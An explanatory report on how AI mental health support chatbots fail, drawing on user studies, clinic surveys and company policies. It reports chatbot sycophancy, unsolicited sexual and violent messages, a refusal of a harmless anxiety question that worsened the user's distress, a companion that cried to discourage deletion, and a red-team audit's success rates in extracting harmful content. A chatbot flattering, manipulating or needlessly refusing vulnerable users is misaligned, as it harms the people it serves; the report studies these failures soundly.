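# How AI mental health support tools fail: harmful content, inconsistency, forgetting and overdependence

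## What these support tools are and how they work

AI mental health support tools are conversational programs that people use for comfort, advice or company when they are struggling. Recent ones mostly run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned language patterns from large amounts of text and writes replies by predicting what text is likely to come next. Some companies design these products for mental health, but most people who want support use one built for something else, so "support tool" here means any LLM-based conversational product that people use for support. The tools cost little, work at any hour and often please their users, but they also fail, mostly because of how they work.

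### Three kinds of tool

A companion app offers a chatbot character that acts as a lasting friend or partner. Replika, one of the best known, lets users choose what sort of relationship they have with the character. About half of its users had a romantic relationship with theirs in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Replika's competitor Character.AI, which offers a range of customisable characters, had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025.

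General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle all kinds of tasks, from writing computer code to talking about a divorce. Their makers did not set out to provide emotional support. But according to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that people can have personal and emotional conversations with their products.

Purpose-built apps are those that companies design and market for mental health. Wysa steers its users towards mindfulness exercises and journaling prompts, and has a button that connects them to crisis services. Safespace is a newer smartphone app built around an LLM. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the app with students. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental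 health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

All three can run on the same LLM. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that the large AI companies supply their models to other firms, which build their own products with them. Much of the difference between a flirtatious companion and a sober wellness app can therefore come from what the company builds around the model.

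In practice, people who use chatbots for mental health support mostly use general-purpose ones. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) asked 276 members of the Belgian public who already used chatbots for support which ones they used. ChatGPT was named in 86.6% of answers, Replika in 2.5% and Character.AI in 0.7%. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, newspapers and lectures, and the average respondent was 45, so the survey may have missed some younger users of companion apps. But among 73 psychology students, whose average age was just under 20, ChatGPT's share was even higher, and only one person named Character.AI.

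### Who uses them

In a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% said they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people. GAO opened its briefing with this finding, which comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026). A year earlier, the same team had found 13.1%, using slightly different wording. In the 2025 survey, use was most common among women and girls (25.0%) and among those aged 18 to 21 (24.1%).

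About 43% of those who had asked for such advice did so at least monthly, and 5.8% daily or almost daily. Nearly two-thirds had told nobody about it. More than nine in ten called the advice at least somewhat helpful, though McBain and colleagues caution that the ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or mental health vary with who was surveyed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a higher share among young adults, while *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts use for companionship at 4%. *A scoping review on the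 mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected surveys of users, in which between 24% and 48.7% turned to chatbots for their mental health.

The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. Only about half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's one in ten adults is roughly one in five chatbot users, not far below the bottom of the range. The top of the range, nearly 49%, comes from a survey of people who had an ongoing psychological condition, according to Bernaerts and colleagues. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a similar pattern within a single study. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI sought mental health support from it, and the share rose to almost half among those in severe psychological distress, for whom a bad answer matters most.

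Such conversations are a small share of what the large assistants handle. One analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which Bernaerts and colleagues cite, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of the total. But OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions, and Diel and colleagues note that this came to more than a million people.

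In the Belgian student sample, 63% said they used a chatbot because it was always available, and 47% because they found it easier to talk to than a real person. More than half of the students were in psychological treatment or had been, and most of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

### The path of a message

Suppose a user writes to a support tool that she has argued with her sister again and can't sleep. Software on the company's servers assembles a much longer text, puts her message at the end, and sends all of it to the model.

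This text begins with the company's standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt and users do not normally see. They cover what product the model is part of, what it should avoid and what it should do if someone mentions self-harm. They also set the persona, which is the tool's stable character and manner of speaking. The instructions for a companion app might describe an affectionate friend with a name and a back story. Those for a purpose-built app might call for short replies and an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought.

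Retrieved memories, if the tool has any, go below the instructions. They come from a memory store, which holds notes or past messages that the company keeps outside the model. The software searches the store for entries relevant to the new message and might retrieve the sister's name, or the fact that the user sleeps badly before exams. The recent conversation comes next, divided into turns, each made up of one message from the user and the tool's reply. Her new message goes last.

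The model processes the whole text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Many current models first write out their reasoning, which is generated the same way and which the user may not see.

Many products check the reply before or while it appears, usually with a classifier, a separate model that labels a message or conversation, for example as showing suicide risk. Some classifiers also check the user's message. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Claude has a classifier for suicide and self-harm that brings up a banner with crisis resources, while Meta publishes a safety classifier for its Llama models and lets developers decide whether to use it. These checks are one part of a tool's safeguards, which are the training, filters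 and product features meant to prevent harmful replies or direct users to help. After sending the reply, the software may save a new note to the memory store.

### Sampling and the context window

The software picks each word partly by chance. If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the software draws among them in roughly those proportions, which is called sampling. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while *T* = 0.5 shifts them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, making the output more predictable. Companies usually keep some randomness because always choosing the most likely word tends to produce flat, repetitive text.

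Small chances of choosing a less likely piece add up over a whole reply. If the most likely piece has a 90% probability at each of 100 steps, the software would choose it every time in only about one of 38,000 attempts. Most of the variants will mean much the same thing, but occasionally an early word determines the direction of the rest. An answer to "should I stop seeing her?" might open with "yes" in one draw and "it depends" in another.

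The model also keeps nothing from the conversation. It seems to remember earlier turns only because the software sends them again every time the user writes. All of this must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account when it writes a reply. Context windows can now hold a long book or more, but a companion app's user can fill one over months, and the software must then cut or summarise some of the text. When a session ends, because the user leaves or starts a new chat, the software stops sending the transcript. Unless it has saved details about the sister in a memory store and adds them to the next evening's session, the model will have no information about her.

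### Training on human ratings

An LLM fresh from its first training continues any text in a plausible way, including cruel or dangerous text. To turn it into something that people want to talk to, developers use human ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks. It gives each reply a score *r*, and in the standard formulation the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

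1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the LLM to produce higher-scoring replies.

The score measures which reply people liked when they read it, not whether anyone later slept better or made peace with a sister. People tend to like being agreed with, and Saltz and Leibowicz list it as a known problem that reward models give agreeable replies higher scores. A reply that sides with the user against her sister may well score higher than one that asks what the sister was upset about. The resulting tendency, called sycophancy, is for the model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. GAO says it has no universal off switch. Companies have to work on it through the reward signals, the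 system prompt and other settings, and users can try to limit it only through custom settings or their own instructions.

### Replaceable models and scripted chatbots

The app on a user's phone connects to a model that runs elsewhere. The company can replace that model at any time, and the user may find out only because the tone changes. Even if the chatbot's persona instructions and stored memories stay the same, a new model can use them to write different replies.

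In June 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, shut down a chatbot after it gave users harmful advice about dieting and weight loss. The charity had offered the chatbot as a source of clinically validated information. De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar (2023) recount in *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* that the company that supplied the chatbot had added an AI component to its products without the charity's administrative staff knowing.

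Older chatbots worked from scripts and carried less of this risk. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and returning stock phrases, often turning the user's words into a question. Woebot and Wysa also began with decision trees and fixed rules, as Bernaerts and colleagues note. A clinician could read every line such a program might send, and the same input followed the same branch of the tree.

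De Choudhury and colleagues write that rule-based programs could not hold open-ended conversations that fitted a user's emotional needs. If a user mentions an argument and says they can't sleep, a script that spots "can't sleep" offers a sleep exercise and ignores the argument. When a message matches no rule, the user gets a stock phrase or nonsense. De Choudhury and colleagues add that LLMs can hold such conversations, but that their specific outputs are hard to control. Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, was shocked when mental health professionals saw it as a way to extend basic support to more people, and he held that no computer program should conduct humane therapy.

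### Where the failures enter

Harmful content comes from the model and reaches the user when the output check fails to catch it. A missed crisis can start earlier, when a classifier fails to flag the user's message before the model responds. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI has found that its safeguards become less reliable as conversations get longer.

Answers can be inconsistent from one reply to the next because of sampling, and over longer periods because the model is replaced. Forgetting happens before the model runs, when the software assembling its input text cuts an old turn or fails to retrieve a note. At the same stage, the software can retrieve a note that is out of date or doesn't belong in the conversation, which can lead to misuse of what a user has disclosed.

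Overdependence is use that a person finds hard to control and that displaces sleep, work, relationships or professional care. It builds up over many exchanges rather than starting at one step in the system, as agreeable replies, a familiar persona and a growing shared history give the user reasons to send another message.

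## What users report: the Replika study and later qualitative research

In an early study, *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents*, Ma, Mei and Su (2023) found that Replika users described harmful replies, lost memories, changes in the chatbot's manner and overdependence. They read 120 randomly chosen posts from r/Replika, the app's largest forum on the discussion site Reddit, along with 2,917 comments on them, by 462 users.

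The three researchers first read the same 20 posts, each labelling the benefits and problems they found without a preset list. They then compared their labels and agreed on a codebook, which is a list of themes with definitions. They divided the other 100 posts among themselves and applied the codebook, revising it until new posts added nothing further. They reworded the comments they quote so that nobody could trace the writers through a search engine. They did not count how many users raised each theme, so the study describes the range of experiences but not how common each one was.

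At the time, Replika's App Store listing advertised a friend who would always listen, as well as help with anxiety, sleep and negative thoughts. Users named their character and chose its looks. They earned points by chatting, which unlocked new personality traits, but only paying subscribers could choose their relationship with the character. In February 2023 the app ran on GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020.

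### Four benefits and five problems

Users valued being able to reach Replika at any hour. One talked to it at three or four in the morning, because their best friend lived an hour away. Many also found it easier to confide in than a person, either because they feared wearing out their friends or because, like one transgender user, they had no support from the people around them. Some used it for practice, and one user said "dating" a Replika had given them the confidence to try dating people. Others called it a mirror that helped them notice patterns in their moods.

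Users described harmful content, including unprompted messages about drugs, violence and murder, and sexual advances that continued after they told the character to stop. One user gave their age as 14 and said the sexual messages had started within four days. The app had no age limit at the time.

Replika also forgot things. It kept a "memory bank" of summarised facts about each user, but people still had to remind it of their hobbies and sometimes their names. One user asked it about the entries in the bank, and it could not answer. The app had saved those facts, which suggests a fault in retrieval. Some users found the lapses funny. Others had hoped for a companion that would remember it was Tuesday and send them to the gym, and some blamed themselves for not trying hard enough.

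Users called the changes that followed a company update to the model "post-update blues". For a few hours to a couple of months, a character would speak differently, seem emotionally distant or lose track of its own sentences. One user compared the effect to drunkenness. Another, whose Replika now gave only short answers, wrote that it felt like losing a friend and that they felt silly for being sad about it. Ma and colleagues liken the distress of the worst-affected users to that of a breakup or a death in the family.

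Forum members advised each other to keep talking to the chatbot as usual and vote its replies up or down until its old character came back. Many said this worked, though the next major update could undo it. The researchers could not tell whether the votes had any effect or the company had fixed the fault in the meantime.

Some users relied on the app more than they wanted to. One could not go for a walk without talking to it and said this was cutting into their eating and sleeping. Users blamed their loneliness and the app's quick, agreeable replies, which one compared to little hits of dopamine.

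The remaining problem, stigma, comes from other people. One user said Replika had healed them and their doctors were amazed, but they couldn't tell the doctors it was a chatbot. Another resented news articles that called people like them delusional or perverted. Ma and colleagues worry that such shame isolates users further and delays them in seeking professional help.

### The case against long-term companions

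Ma and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not suitable as long-term companions for mental well-being. They argue that Replika could not block harmful content, retain new information or keep a consistent manner through an update. They attribute these failures to the LLM itself, which has learned patterns of language without modelling logic, facts, emotions or morality. Human friends and therapists, they add, are unlikely to turn antisocial, lose their memory or change how they speak in this way.

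The Replika study draws broad conclusions from one app. A company could reduce forgetting and changes in the chatbot's manner without a better LLM, by improving how its software retrieves notes and by replacing the model less often. The comparison with human companions also leaves out users who had none. For someone with nobody to call at four in the morning, the alternative to Replika may be no conversation at all.

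Some of the complaints also reflect the technology of the time. The original GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at once, which an evening's chat could exceed, and it predates most of the safety training that companies now use. These limits partly explain why characters lost track of a conversation or brought up murder unprompted. Other complaints are less dated, because companies still decide when to change the model and companion apps still reply immediately at any hour.

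Ma and colleagues mainly advise designers to restrain the features that make an LLM seem human, such as Replika's 3D bodies and synthetic voices, and to make sure users understand that they are talking to a machine. They also want tools to build on users' growing confidence and steer them towards other people and professional help. They point to Clova Care Call, a South Korean public health service in which human operators work with a chatbot and decide when to step in. They propose public education to counter stigma, and call for research on marginalised users, who may turn to these apps because they cannot get care. They tested none of these ideas. Making a character seem less human may also make it less comforting.

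### Attachment, guilt and loss

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues raised the same difficulty a few months earlier in *Too human and not human enough* (2022). They searched r/Replika for words about mental health and analysed 582 posts that 500 users wrote between June 2017 and April 2021. The earliest posts describe a simpler product because, as Scientific American notes, sophisticated LLMs were not available when Replika launched in 2017.

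Harmful or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 of the posts and positive ones in 144. Some posts contained both. Several users who had been suicidal said Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a lifeline. Most credited the companionship, and few mentioned the app's mental health exercises.

Ma and colleagues attributed over-reliance to loneliness and to fast, agreeable replies. Laestadius and colleagues found that users also became over-reliant because the character seemed to need them. Replikas often said they had been lonely and had missed the user. One user felt guilty for not talking to their Replika enough and imagined her waiting by the phone. Another told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

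The researchers call this role-taking, which means that users consider the chatbot's supposed feelings and sometimes put them ahead of their own, as people do in unhealthy relationships with each other. They think this distinguishes dependence on a companion chatbot from dependence on social media. Users did this even when they knew that Replika was software. One user wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them really loved each other.

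These posts also show that updates distressed users well before 2023. After each significant update, the forum filled with unhappy messages. One user had assumed that even their Replika now hated them, and was relieved to learn from the forum that the company had changed the software. The worst disruption came in late 2020, when users said the company had moved many free features into its paid subscription. Some who could not afford the subscription wrote of self-harm and suicidal thoughts. A technically better model would not have prevented this distress, because the cause was a pricing decision.

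Jaime Banks interviewed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. According to the scoping review by Diel and colleagues, the users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

Teenagers on Character.AI's forum describe a similar overreliance. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for support or creative play. The researchers compared the posts with a standard list of six signs of behavioural addiction and found accounts that matched them. The signs include needing more of an activity over time, feeling bad without it and relapsing after quitting. The teenagers reported lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships.

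Replika's users mourned restrictions and other unwelcome changes to the app, but changes of this kind helped some of these teenagers to stop. Others stopped because they recognised the harm or became more involved in life offline again. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore ask designers to make leaving easy and to meet the needs that brought young people to the app. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after the period they studied, and Replika now officially admits only adults.

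*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance, draws on dozens of Reddit forums. It includes 9,172 quotations from Character.AI's forum and 2,635 from ChatGPT's, so it covers more than apps built to play a character.

### Coldness, insults and refusals

Ma and colleagues' examples of harmful content are mostly about drugs, violence and sex. A much larger study of the same forum, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds a kind of harm that filters for dangerous topics would miss. The study collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted by March 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand, and the LLM GPT-4o labelled the rest using their definitions.

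Of the excerpts that contained harmful behaviour, 34% involved harassment or violence and 19% false information. Verbal abuse and hate made up 9%, encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm 7%, and apparent breaches of privacy 4%. The remaining 26% were what the researchers call relational transgressions, in which the chatbot broke the rules of the relationship it was supposed to offer. Half of these were cases of disregard. For example, when a user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The reply contained no dangerous content, but it enraged the user.

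Zhang and colleagues also sort harms by who starts them and how directly the chatbot takes part. A chatbot that insults someone unprompted is a "perpetrator", and one that brings up drug use and makes it sound attractive is an "instigator". If the user starts the harmful behavior, the chatbot is a "facilitator" when it helps or joins in, and an "enabler" when it approves or doesn't object. The distinction helps in choosing a fix, because better training data may stop a chatbot from insulting people, while an enabling reply calls for a system that detects harmful behavior in the user's messages.

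The percentages need careful interpretation. Some of the violence comes from a popular game in which forum members gave their Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. The privacy category includes messages in which Replika only implied that it was spying on someone, and these messages are not evidence that it was.

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 adults who had lived with mental health problems and had felt psychologically worse after using a chatbot. About 70% of the incidents the participants described involved ChatGPT, and more than half had begun with a request for advice. Around half interfered with daily life. For 7.6%, the effects lasted up to a year or longer.

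The researchers used the answers to list 19 harmful chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 kinds of context. Many entries match what Replika's users reported, including attachment, harmful suggestions and inconsistency. One person kept getting apologies and completely different answers to the same question. Other entries are new. One respondent asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot refused without properly explaining why, which made the anxiety worse. Another brought up a problem with a friendship, and the chatbot dismissed it with a relentlessly upbeat reply.

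The lists of contexts explain why the same reply can do more harm in some cases than in others. Chandra and colleagues built two composite stories from the survey. In one, a chatbot gives bad advice to a restless man, who only stops trusting it. In the other, it gives bad advice to a woman struggling with her body image, and her condition gets worse.

Users also want conflicting things when it comes to refusals. In the researchers' workshops, seven people with experience of mental health problems wanted chatbots to respond with empathy, ask questions before offering solutions and be clear about what they cannot do. They also recommended that a chatbot withdraw safely from some conversations, and one wanted filters to stop it giving any medical advice. But withdrawal had hurt the person who asked about anxiety. An explanation and a realistic alternative might make a refusal less hurtful, though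 the workshops did not test this.

### Patients at a German clinic

Forum members and people recruited for their bad experiences are likely to have strong views. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) instead questioned patients in the order they arrived at a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at a German university hospital. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 812 patients answered the main question, and 245 (30%) said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Most of those 245 named ChatGPT.

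On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients rated the chatbots an average of 72 for being understandable, 59 overall and 50 for trustworthiness. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121, about two-thirds, had found it unhelpful. Ma and colleagues list support on demand as a benefit, but having a chatbot available in a crisis did not help most of these patients. Patients defined "crisis" for themselves and nobody saw the conversations, so the replies may have been poor, or the situations may have been beyond what any text could do.

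A hundred patients also described their use in their own words. Seventeen mentioned acute distress or suicidal thoughts, and one had turned to a chatbot for someone to talk to while planning a suicide attempt. Some uses may have reinforced patients' illnesses. Patients with eating disorders had asked for help with counting calories or losing weight, and anxious patients had repeatedly asked whether a symptom might mean cancer.

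The drawbacks patients named included false information and the AI's tendency to agree with whatever they had said before. Only one patient described compulsive use, in sharp contrast to the companion forums. But the question wasn't about compulsion, and Diel and colleagues found that patients who wrote an answer were older than those who left it blank.

The clinic's researchers note that therapists are unlikely to know about such use unless they ask. Some of the young Americans and Belgian students surveyed also kept their use secret, but the figures do not show whether they were ashamed or saw no reason to mention it. Shame is a likelier explanation when people are closely attached to a chatbot. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, participants formed deep attachments to the chatbots while denying that they had real human qualities, and struggled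 to reconcile these relationships with social norms. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, so Ma and colleagues' fifth problem may extend well beyond companion apps.

### What personal accounts can establish

A screenshot of a chatbot agreeing that a user should hurt themselves is enough to show that such a reply can occur. Personal accounts cannot show how often failures happen, but they can reveal problems that a tester would not think to look for, such as guilt about deleting a character, and they record what a failure felt like.

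Zhang and colleagues found harmful behaviour in 29% of their excerpts, but people post the conversations that upset, amuse or move them. Suppose 5% of an app's users have had a harmful conversation, and they are five times as likely to post as everyone else. They would make up about 21% of the people who post, roughly four times their true share. Nobody knows how much more likely such users really are to post, so nobody can use the forum to estimate how many users have had harmful conversations.

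Searching by keyword narrows the sample further. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so their posts came from teenagers who already saw their use as a problem. Ma and colleagues avoided this by sampling at random, but the sample they call representative represents only r/Replika, whose members care enough about the app to discuss it with strangers. The three Replika studies also used the same forum over overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement across three separate groups of users.

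Causes are as hard to establish as rates. Most posts describe a single moment, and the lonely people in Laestadius and colleagues' sample generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. Forum posts cannot show whether the app made them lonelier, or what would have happened without it. Users' theories about the software also call for caution. Some users blamed Replika's aggression on "toxic users" whose conversations had trained it, which is possible, but they couldn't see the training data.

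### The evidence as a whole

Diel and colleagues set these accounts alongside other kinds of research in a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without combining the results into one estimate. They searched five databases in September 2025, ran a supplementary search that November, and included 119 articles about harm to mental health from LLM-based chatbots.

| Topic | Articles | Main kinds of study | Reviewers' judgement |
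|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Theory and commentary | Speculative; rates and effects unclear |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to set prompts, 5 interview studies | Poor replies do occur; their effect on users is unmeasured |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking and study | 15 | Surveys, interviews, 3 experiments | Strongest evidence, with worse performance after handing over tasks |
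| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies, 6 interview studies, 4 forum analyses | Linked to poor mental health; cause unsettled |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | 6 theoretical articles, 1 test of replies | Largely speculative |

The strongest evidence therefore concerns schoolwork and other mental tasks, which have little to do with emotional support. Studies of emotional support most often send a chatbot an invented message and grade the reply. This can show that a reply is poor, but a real user might ignore it. Interviews and forum posts give better evidence of the effect on people, but they have the selection problems described above. Only two of the 29 articles on mental health support examined real patients' conversations with a chatbot. The only survey in that group suggests that regular users rarely encounter harmful content, while r/Replika gives a very different impression.

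The review is tilted toward harms because the team left out studies that focused on benefits, and they warn against reading their results as a sign that chatbots do more harm than good. They also included preprints and did not grade the quality of individual studies, so the counts in the table show what researchers have studied but give little indication of how well they studied it.

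## Harmful content the tools produce, and how filters let it through

How often users get harmful replies depends heavily on the product, because companies' safeguards differ widely. A large product usually combines training, standing instructions, classifiers, age controls and human review. Each of these works from limited information, so harmful text tends to get through when none of them has access to the fact that makes it harmful, such as the user's age or illness.

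### The layers of safeguards

Developers first train the model by giving it examples of dangerous requests with replies that decline them, and by marking down replies that comply. This makes the model much less likely to write, for example, that a user would be better off dead, and every product that runs on it benefits. But developers cannot anticipate every situation, and the training ends before a user's conversation begins, so it includes nothing about that particular user. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that the training's effect can also weaken over a long conversation.

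Standing instructions adapt the model to one product, for example by ruling out dieting advice in a wellness app. They take little work to run. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots talking to simulated users with delusions and growing distress, includes a fixed safety instruction that adds no work at each turn. But the instruction stays the same whatever the user writes. Everything else in the context window, including the persona and any shared history, can also weaken its effect, and the model isn't forced to follow it.

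A classifier that checks the user's message can stop the exchange before the model answers, and one that checks the reply can block it or add a banner. Each classifier scores the text, and the software acts if the score passes a threshold. All the companies that Saltz and Leibowicz compared have filters for suicide-related words or phrases in a single turn. Such a filter can't use what the user said in earlier turns, and it checks only for the categories its developers chose.

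Age controls apply stricter rules to minors, but young users can often give a false age, and the stricter rules can themselves fail. Two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Common Sense Media, a US child safety nonprofit, reported that most of the product's special safeguards had failed in testing. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reports that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when users discussed self-harm and suicide. Common Sense Media found failures in five areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. That rating is the group's judgement of how much risk is tolerable, not an estimate of how many teenagers come to harm.

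At some companies, staff also read conversations that the software has flagged. They can notice context that a classifier misses, but they don't see conversations that weren't flagged, and they often read the flagged ones only after the user has seen the reply. Reviewing just one conversation from each of the million or more ChatGPT users whom OpenAI estimated to be in severe distress would also take more than 4,000 people a 40-hour week, at ten minutes per conversation.

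Reviewers can do little with what they find. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might report imminent threats to other people but was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Sometimes nobody else knows of the danger. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) recounts how Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. But people who have lived through a crisis told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can itself be dangerous, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

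Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to measure how much protection companies add around the model. They made 420 multi-turn attempts to get harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and about a third succeeded. Where they could, they tested both the consumer app and the API, the interface that other firms' products use to reach the model.

Gemini produced the content in 67% of attempts through its app and 62% through its API, so the app's extra layers seem to have added no protection. ChatGPT produced it in 38% of attempts through its app and 62% through its API, but the app mostly ran a different model, which may explain the gap. Claude almost never produced it through either route. Meta AI produced it in only 5% of attempts because a classifier usually blocked the request before the model could answer.

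Self-harm was one of six kinds of harm in the audit, and the testers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so these rates do not apply to ordinary users in distress. But the results matter for companion and purpose-built apps that rely on another company's API, because these apps inherit the safety training of the model they choose, and their makers may have to add the remaining layers of protection themselves.

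### What the companies document

Saltz and Leibowicz compared what six companies had published about suicide and self-harm by February 2026.

| Company and product | Documented response to self-harm | Age rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Classifier that brings up a crisis banner; automated audits for agreement with hopeless thoughts | Adults only |
| DeepSeek | No mention in its terms of use; no public safety framework | Refers to national age laws |
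| Google (Gemini) | Filter for dangerous content; points to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | Parental controls for those aged 13 and under |
| Meta (Llama) | Classifier, blocking and banners that developers can choose to use | Separate approach to teenagers' safety |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathy, calming exercises, crisis lines and referral to professional care | Protections for teenagers |
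| xAI (Grok) | Ban on promoting self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly given inconsistently | Minimum age 13, with a "Kid's Mode" |

The companies differ most over whether the chatbot should keep talking. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings and perhaps offer a grounding exercise, which directs attention to what the person can see, hear and touch. Google's policy is to stop and refer the user elsewhere once its system classifies a message as very probably about self-harm or suicide. The sample replies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected range from several sympathetic paragraphs with a list of helplines to a two-sentence refusal with one link.

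The published policies reveal much less about how companies detect risk or decide whether a response has worked. A company with a good policy can therefore still have a poor product, and outsiders would have to test the product to find out. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* also examines companies' public documents, and adds the criterion of whether a company explains who was accountable when something went wrong and how it fixed the problem.

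### Sexual and violent content that nobody asked for

The Replika user who gave their age as 14 and received sexual messages within days had not asked for them. A companion app's persona helps explain why. If someone tells a general-purpose assistant that they have had a bad day, a sexual reply is very unlikely, because the assistant's instructions describe a helper. A companion's instructions may describe a loving partner, and its memory store may contain earlier flirting, which makes an intimate reply to the same message fairly probable. If the company also trains the model on replies that its most enthusiastic users liked, the probability rises further.

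Threatening content may arise in a similar way. Jealous and possessive lovers are common in fiction, and a model trained on fiction can imitate them once a conversation starts to resemble such a story.

An output filter has trouble with sexual content because one user may want the same sentence that another has begged the chatbot to stop sending. An app that sells romance to adults cannot block all sexual language without breaking its product. General-purpose assistants can face the same problem. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, xAI allows "spicy" or explicit content in some of Grok's modes while forbidding content that promotes harm to human life. To identify unacceptable messages, the filter would need the user's age and a record of whether they had agreed to sexual content, and neither appears in the chatbot's reply.

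A company could keep a record, outside the model, of the user's age and any request to stop. It could leave sexual content off until an adult turns it on, and turn it off again when the user says "stop". The user would then not have to rely on the model retaining the request. Minors could still lie about their age, and some adults would object to proving theirs.

Such replies also come from chatbots in the role of therapist, not just those with an intimate persona. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* covers two studies of popular LLMs and apps in this role. When researchers sent messages that simulated mental health distress, some chatbots replied with harmful language about sexual assault and suicide.

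### Ordinary advice and the wrong reader

Advice to eat less is ordinary for many adults but dangerous for someone with anorexia. Tessa, the chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association shut down in 2023, failed by giving this kind of advice. A self-harm classifier probably wouldn't flag it, since similar sentences appear in health magazines.

Tessa was only partly generative. Researchers had designed it as a scripted programme to help prevent eating disorders. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a question-and-answer feature, which its chief executive said in 2023 used generative AI. The dieting advice probably came from this feature, because specialists had written the scripted lessons. Tessa is therefore weak evidence about how today's LLMs would handle the same questions.

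Anyone using the charity's chatbot was likely to be worried about an eating disorder, so a standing instruction could have ruled out weight-loss advice for everyone. When a stranger asks ChatGPT for a meal plan, there is no similar reason to suspect an eating disorder, and refusing everyone would be absurd. Yet some of the German clinic's patients with eating disorders had asked chatbots for just this sort of help.

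The model has to pick up on hints instead, and chatbots are not yet good at this. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots. Clinicians write the scenarios to include both open and subtle signs of risk, and the chatbots have trouble with the subtle ones.

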